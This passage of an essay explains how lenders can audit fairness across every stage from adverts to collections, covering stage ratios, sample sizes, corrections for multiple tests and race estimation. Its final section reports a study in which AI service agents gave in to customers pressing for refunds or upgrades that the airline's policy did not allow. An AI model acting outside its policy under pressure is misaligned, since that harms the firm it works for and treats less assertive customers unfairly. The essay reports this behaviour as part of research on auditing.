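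Regulators have not filled this gap. A commenter on the 2026 rule suggested that the CFPB use its examination and settlement records to estimate what consumers would lose. The agency refused because settlements are an unknown share of all possible cases and firms often settle without admitting wrongdoing. These objections to the data are fair, but they also mean that the agency could not estimate how much harm the effects test had prevented in almost fifty years.

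There is even less evidence that the other frameworks work. Raji and colleagues illustrated SMACTR with imaginary products. The NIST framework is voluntary, so firms that adopt it may already have been more careful. The Consumer Duty applied to nearly all retail financial firms at once, which leaves few unaffected firms for comparison. The main lesson from New York City's narrower hiring law is that employers can fail to publish an audit with little consequence.

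Stronger evidence comes from rules that set a numerical limit or target for one stage, such as the CARD Act's fee limits and the variance targets for Meta's housing adverts. Researchers could measure the effects of both because each rule defined the outcome and did not apply to some cards or adverts. A duty to deliver good outcomes covers many more harms, but researchers have much less to measure.

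The change to Regulation B could allow a comparison of this kind. Mortgage lenders still face disparate impact claims under federal law and card issuers mostly do not, while some states have kept the doctrine for both. If approval gaps on cards widened after July 2026 in states without such a law, but not in New Jersey, which has one, the old rule was probably keeping them smaller. But only mortgage lenders have to publish their applicants' race, so the card issuers, whose behaviour is most likely to change, hold the data needed to check this.

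## What an audit across stages needs in practice

No framework requires a lender to follow the same people from the first advert to the last bill, but a lender can choose to do so. If the hypothetical lender in the opening example did this, it would find that, of the 10,000 equally eligible people in each group, 1,080 in group A and 528 in group B end up with a card and no wrongful fees.

### Mapping the stages and choosing whom to follow

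The audit team first lists every stage, who runs it, and which records show who entered and who got through.

| Stage | Who runs it | Records the audit needs |
|---|---|---|
| Adverts | Marketing team; advertising platform | Size of the target audience and number of people reached, by group |
| Application | Product team; identity-check vendor | Each screen started and finished; each identity check and its result |
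| Decision | Credit-risk department | Every application, including unfinished and withdrawn ones |
| Servicing | Operations staff; call-centre contractor | Date of each dispute and reply; fees charged and refunded |
| Collections | Collections team; outside agency | Requests for hardship help, plans offered, lawsuits |

Galdón-Clavell drew up a similar map for Barcelona's job agency and noted what the agency could not see at each stage. For example, the search platform listed matching candidates, but nobody recorded the people it left out, so the agency could not check whether the search missed one group more often than another. A lender that finds such a gap should start keeping the record at once, because it usually cannot reconstruct the missing data later.

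Staff may also overlook steps that only customers run into, such as the second form that stopped many Apple Card disputes. Vecchione and colleagues describe how community groups helped design and run early audits of housing discrimination. A lender could likewise ask customers to go through its process and correct the map.

Next, the team should fix the starting population before seeing any results, so that nobody can pick the most flattering baseline. Galdón-Clavell used Spain's official labour force survey, in which women made up 47.6% of Barcelona's workforce, compared with 51.5% of the agency's registered candidates. A card issuer could use census figures for its market or a credit bureau's list of people who meet the issuer's minimum criteria. The bureau's list is closer to the people who could get the card, but it excludes anyone whom other lenders' past decisions pushed below the minimum.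 If the team reports results for both, readers can see how much the results depend on the choice.

The team then links the records by replacing each person's name with the same random code in every department's files. Without the code, a person who applied three times would count as three applicants, and the team couldn't tell whether the customers with late disputes were the ones who had struggled with the form. Advertising platforms rarely share data on individuals, so the team will usually have to use totals for each group at the advert stage.

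### Finding the stage that costs group B most

The team calculates each stage's ratio and multiplies it by the ratios of the earlier stages. For this lender, the running product falls from 0.75 after the adverts to 0.60, 0.55 and finally 0.49. To see which stage matters most, the team works out what the final product would be if each stage in turn treated group B as well as group A while the others stayed the same.

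| Stage repaired | Good outcomes in group B | Ratio for the whole process |
|---|---|---|
| None | 528 | 0.49 |
| Adverts | 704 | 0.65 |
| Application | 660 | 0.61 |
| Decision | 576 | 0.53 |
| Servicing | 594 | 0.55 |
| Adverts and application | 880 | 0.81 |

The adverts harm group B most. Repairing them would add 176 good outcomes, while repairing only the decision would add 48. The lender could raise the overall ratio above 0.80 by repairing the adverts and the application form, without changing its scoring model.

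The calculation assumes that the extra people would behave like those who already get through, which may be wrong. It also counts a missed advert and a wrongful fee as equally bad. Most people would rather miss an advert, and the lender also charges wrongful fees to 120 people in group A. It therefore has good reason to fix its billing first, even though the adverts affect the ratio more.

### Testing the cause and checking every stage again

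A low ratio shows where people in group B drop out but not why. To find out why, the lender can run two copies of an advert with different settings to similar audiences, as Imana and colleagues did on Facebook. It can also show a shorter version of the form to a random half of visitors. Paired testers suit enquiries and phone calls, where staff use their own judgment and may leave no record.

Some changes, such as retraining a call centre, are hard to assign to individual customers. The lender can use a staged roll-out for these. It might retrain one centre in January and another in April, choosing the order at random, and compare the retrained centres with those still waiting. Every centre eventually gets the training, so managers have less reason to object.

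After each repair, the team measures every stage again. Suppose the lender fixes its adverts and they now reach 4,000 people in group B. Only 36% of those people complete an application, down from 40%, and 75% of the borrowers avoid wrongful fees, down from 80%. Group B then has 594 good outcomes instead of the expected 704. An auditor who rechecked only the adverts would report a ratio of 1.00 and miss that more than half of the expected gain was lost. The team would need a comparison group to tell whether the repair caused the later losses or just brought in different people.

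### How many people the audit needs

A small sample can hide a real gap. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the number of people an auditor needs. With two groups of equal size, it becomes:

people needed per group = 7.85 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] ÷ (a − b)²

Here a and b are the two groups' rates, and the 7.85 comes from accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a real gap. Detecting the lender's gap in approvals, 60% against 55%, requires about 1,530 applicants per group. A gap half as wide requires about four times as many. The lender has 2,000 applicants in one group and 1,200 in the other, which gives it a 79% chance of detecting the gap.

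Fewer people reach the later stages of a process, so differences between groups are harder to detect there. Suppose 50 borrowers in group A and 30 in group B ask for a payment plan, and collectors grant one to 30 borrowers in group A and 12 in group B. Group B's approval rate is 0.67 times group A's, but the gap of 20 percentage points is only 1.8 standard errors, so it could be chance. The lender would need about 94 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size at the 5% significance level.

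Some measures need far more data because they count only part of each group. If one borrower in ten defaults, a test of how often the model spots defaulters needs about ten times as many borrowers as a test that counts every borrower. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit tool for medical risk models, simulated a gap of five percentage points in a measure of this kind. With 8,000 patients per group, the test detected the gap 73% of the time. All 78 groups in its benchmark were smaller than that, with a median of 308 patients.

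A group can be too small for any result to count as evidence. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculate the minimum size. If a lender refuses half of all applicants, a group of ten would need at least nine refusals to show a disadvantage. If the lender refuses 90%, a group would need at least 35 people to show one, even if all of them were refused.

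For small groups, Ferrara and colleagues propose a test that estimates a range for the gap between groups. The auditor starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely, updates this with the actual counts, and finds the range of gaps that contains 95% of the resulting probability. The test finds a disparity only if that range excludes zero. For the payment plans, the range runs from roughly 2 points in group B's favour to 40 points against it, so the test finds no disparity, but the range is too wide to rule out a large one. The team could combine several quarters of data or read all 80 files.

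The Barcelona audit had too few non-binary candidates, 285 of about 497,000 entries, to give strong evidence at every stage. The agency shortlisted 3.5% of them, compared with 11.9% of men, so about 10 made the shortlist when the men's rate would have produced 34. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Galdón-Clavell also reports that none of them reached an employer, but this is weak evidence because the agency forwarded only about 0.5% of Spanish candidates, which would be one or two people in a group this size.

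### Many tests, many false alarms

If the lender compares five groups with a reference group at each of six stages, it runs 30 tests. Even if it treats everyone equally, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the chance of at least one is 79% if the tests are independent. A lender that tests one fair stage every month also has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) studies methods for auditors who keep checking as data arrive and who set in advance how large a gap they will tolerate.

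The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) describes. The auditor divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 30 tests has to reach 0.17%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but it also hides real gaps. The lender's approval gap would no longer count as significant, because its p-value is about 0.6%, meaning that chance would produce a gap that large 0.6% of the time if approval rates were equal.

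The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) applies to fairness audits, is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps the auditor flags. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives the one at rank k a limit of 5% × k ÷ (number of tests). The auditor then finds the largest p-value that is within its limit, and flags that gap and every gap with a smaller p-value.

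Suppose a lender runs ten tests and the smallest p-values are 0.1%, 0.6%, 1.2% and 3%, with the rest above 20%. The limits for the first four ranks are 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% and 2%, so the auditor flags three gaps. With the Bonferroni correction, the auditor would flag only one.

Neither method makes up for splitting an audit's data too finely. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) compares methods on 1,000 simulated people in 26 groups, or about 38 people each, and counts both missed violations and false flags. By the formula from Singh and colleagues, an auditor comparing two groups of that size would have a good chance of detecting only gaps of about 30 percentage points or more. A lender can therefore choose a few main tests in advance, such as the ratio for the whole process and for each stage, and treat finer breakdowns as leads to check on the next quarter's data.

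### When the lender has to estimate race

Outside the mortgage market, US lenders usually have to estimate race from surname and address with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) tested a version that also uses first names on 1.85 million North Carolina voters, who state their own race when they register. The method classed 140,072 of the 433,825 Black voters, almost a third, as white.

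These errors mix the groups together. Suppose a quarter of the applicants whom the method puts in group B really belong to group A, and a tenth of those it puts in group A belong to group B. If the errors are unrelated to approval, the lender's measured approval rates become 59.5% for group A and 56.3% for group B. The gap shrinks from 5 points to about 3.3, or 1.8 standard errors, and the auditor might attribute it to chance.

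Errors in estimated race can also exaggerate a gap. Xin and colleagues matched the voters to average car insurance prices for their postcode, age and sex. Black voters faced prices $2.66 a month higher than white voters by self-reported race, but $3.42 higher by estimated race. Mixing the two groups through misclassification would, by itself, have cut the gap to $1.71. It grew because the method is more likely to class someone as Black if they live in a mostly Black area, where prices were higher.

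*STRATA* (2025) notes that BISG often misclassifies minority residents of affluent areas as white. A larger sample does not fix the problem. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Imputed Demographic Disparity Estimates* (2024) concludes that BISG's errors come mostly from bias rather than random noise.

Auditors who have only the probability that each applicant is Black can measure an approval gap more accurately with regression than with weighting, which many of them use. Weighting counts an applicant with an 80% chance of being Black as 0.8 of a Black applicant and 0.2 of a white one. Suppose the true approval rates are 60% for white applicants and 55% for Black applicants. Applicants with a 20% chance of being Black will then have an approval rate of 59%, and those with an 80% chance will have a rate of 56%. With equal numbers of each, weighting gives a gap of only 1.8 points. Regression measures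 how the approval rate changes with the probability. The rate falls by 3 points as the probability rises by 0.6, so it would fall by 5 points from 0 to 1, which is the true gap.

Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, prove that the regression works if surname and address are connected with approval only through race. Address often fails this condition because it also reflects income, so they suggest using surnames alone and adjusting for applicants' incomes. In a partly simulated test on Los Angeles mortgage data, their approach reduced the error in the ratio of Black to white approval rates from 10.6 percentage points to 2.2. All three work for Stratyfy, which sells software to lenders, but they published the proof for others to check.

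The method used to estimate applicants' race can affect an audit's findings. Fisher and colleagues cite research on small business loan applications in which weighting with BISG gave an approval gap of 1.4 points, while estimating race from photographs gave 2.3. A lender that also offers mortgages could test its method on mortgage applicants, who can state their race. Paired testing avoids the problem because the auditor decides which name or tester the lender sees.

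### Records held by vendors and limits on linking

Vendors often withhold how their software works, as TalentClue did in Barcelona. An auditor can still learn much by counting who goes into the vendor's system and who comes out, and by sending it matched test cases. The formulas from Singh and colleagues require no more access than this. The lender needs the right to run these tests and to receive a dated record of every result, and it can most easily obtain that right before it signs the contract. Galdón-Clavell recommends that public agencies make this access a condition of purchase.

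A linked file that combines someone's estimated race, advert history, debts and phone calls would do serious damage if it leaked, and people who applied for a card may not expect the lender to compile it. To limit these risks, one team can hold the file, give each department only the totals for its stage, and delete the codes when the audit ends.

Totals can also expose private data if people request them often enough. Black and colleagues describe a lender whose model-builders can use a tool that estimates bias without showing them anyone's race. The lender limits how often they can run it, because someone who tried 150 small variations could work out the hidden data. A team that answers questions about linked records would need a similar limit.

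### Cost, responsibility and the missing pass mark

Paired testers and linked records are expensive, and smaller lenders have few staff to spare. Counting how many people enter and leave each stage is fairly cheap, and a lender can then save the expensive tests for the stage that loses the most people. With these counts, a lender may also avoid spending its whole budget on a fairer scoring model when most people are lost at other stages.

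Another complaint is that auditors blame a firm for things it does not control, such as an advertising platform's software. The team can reduce this problem by recording whether the lender runs each stage, pays someone else to run it, or can only observe it. A lender has some responsibility for the stages it pays for, because it can change an outside collector's instructions or leave an advertising platform that will not share data. It has much less responsibility for credit scores that resulted from other lenders' decisions.

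A harder objection is that an audit across stages gives no clear pass or fail. A point-of-decision audit gives one number to compare with 0.80, while this audit gives several ratios, failure rates and ranges. Even the single number is less clear than it seems, because lenders have no official pass mark for the decision. One engineer told Black and colleagues that the job would be easier if the CFPB set a number. A lender can set its own limits in advance, such as investigating whenever the ratio for the whole process falls below 0.80 or more than 2% of dispute replies are late. But a regulator still needs rules it can enforce, and a deadline for answering disputes is much easier to enforce than a ratio that depends on a contested baseline. The audit across stages is therefore better suited to showing which deadlines or limits a firm needs than to replacing them.

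### When a one-step audit is enough

Some processes have only one step that matters. Suppose a lender reviews all its cardholders once a year and cuts the interest rate for those who qualify. Cardholders don't have to see an advert, fill in a form or accept an offer. The lender's records cover everyone who could have benefited, so an audit of that decision is enough.

A one-step audit also makes sense if the lender has recently measured the other stages, found small losses and changed nothing since. It suits specific questions, such as whether a new scoring model refuses more people in group B than the old one, and legal claims about a particular practice.

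A lender should act on a bad result at one step without waiting for the full audit. An approval ratio of 0.60, for example, is good reason to look for a fairer model now. A good result at one step, however, is little evidence about the others.

### AI agents that handle several stages

An AI agent (a language model that can look up records and take actions) could answer a customer's first question, help with the application, request documents and later handle a dispute, sometimes in one conversation. The stages would then no longer have separate departments and files, so the auditor would have to identify each stage in the agent's log, the full record of what the customer wrote and what the agent replied, looked up and did.

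In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) gave four language models matched job candidates, loan applicants and patients who differed only in names suggesting race and sex. They also varied the instructions, for instance by asking the model to reason first. After correction for multiple tests, 4 of 34 combinations of model, task and instructions showed a significant difference. All four were in hiring, and in each the names suggesting white men scored lowest, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. The lending results are evidence against a large bias in these models but not against a moderate one.

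Morla and colleagues also identified a mistake that is easy to make in such tests. Their first draft compared the spread of scores across six groups of names with the difference between two identical runs, found a ratio of about 2.4, and treated it as substantial bias. But even if names have no effect, the highest and lowest of six random scores lie about 2.25 times as far apart, on average, as two random scores. The researchers recommend 36 sets of matched profiles with three runs of each. Such tests cost little, since 1,080 calls to a small commercial model cost about $2.20.

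Each test was a single call to a model, which Morla and colleagues acknowledge cannot show how differences build up over a conversation. Suppose an agent asks 20% of group A and 30% of group B for extra documents, and half of those it asks give up. Out of 1,000 people in each group, 900 from group A and 850 from group B reach the decision. If the agent approves 60% of both, a test of its decisions gives an approval ratio of 1.00, and the cause of the 50-person gap appears only in the log.

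Final results can hide errors that are visible in the logs. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, studied a test in which 13 AI models act as an airline's service agent for a simulated customer. They read the logs and found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks, such as an answer counted as correct that contradicted the airline's own policy. When they removed those tasks, the average share of tasks that a model solved in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

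Models with similar scores also behaved differently in the logs. When customers pushed for refunds or upgrades that the policy did not allow, GPT-4 Turbo gave in roughly four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer models have replaced both, but the weakness matters for fairness because an agent that makes exceptions for persistent customers will probably make fewer for people who are less confident or less fluent in English. Kirgis and colleagues did not vary who the customers were, so they could not test this.

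Other researchers have measured bias within conversations. *Fairness Evaluation and Inference Level Mitigation in LLMs* (2025) calculates the share of biased replies at each turn, because bias can accumulate or return after a fair start. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) analysed 8 million transcripts of conversations between AI agents with different stated identities. Each model had its own pattern of treating identities differently, which stayed stable across several sets of questions. Neither study followed loan customers from enquiry to dispute.

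A lender could combine these methods by sending matched simulated customers through the whole process and marking in each log when the customer got an answer, started the form, received a request for documents, received a decision and had a dispute resolved. It could then calculate the same ratios as for the two-group lender. Kirgis and colleagues recommend logging the full instructions and the agent's actions, writing precise rules for classifying what happened, and checking a sample of the classifications by hand.

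Another AI model would probably read most of the logs, and it could be biased too. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) tests models that grade call-centre conversations. It measures how often a verdict flips, and how far scores move, when only the identity of the people involved changes. The lender can run the same test on its log reader. Kirgis and colleagues accept that reading long logs with the best models can be expensive, but point out that the reader reads each log only a few times, while the agent reprocesses the conversation at every step.
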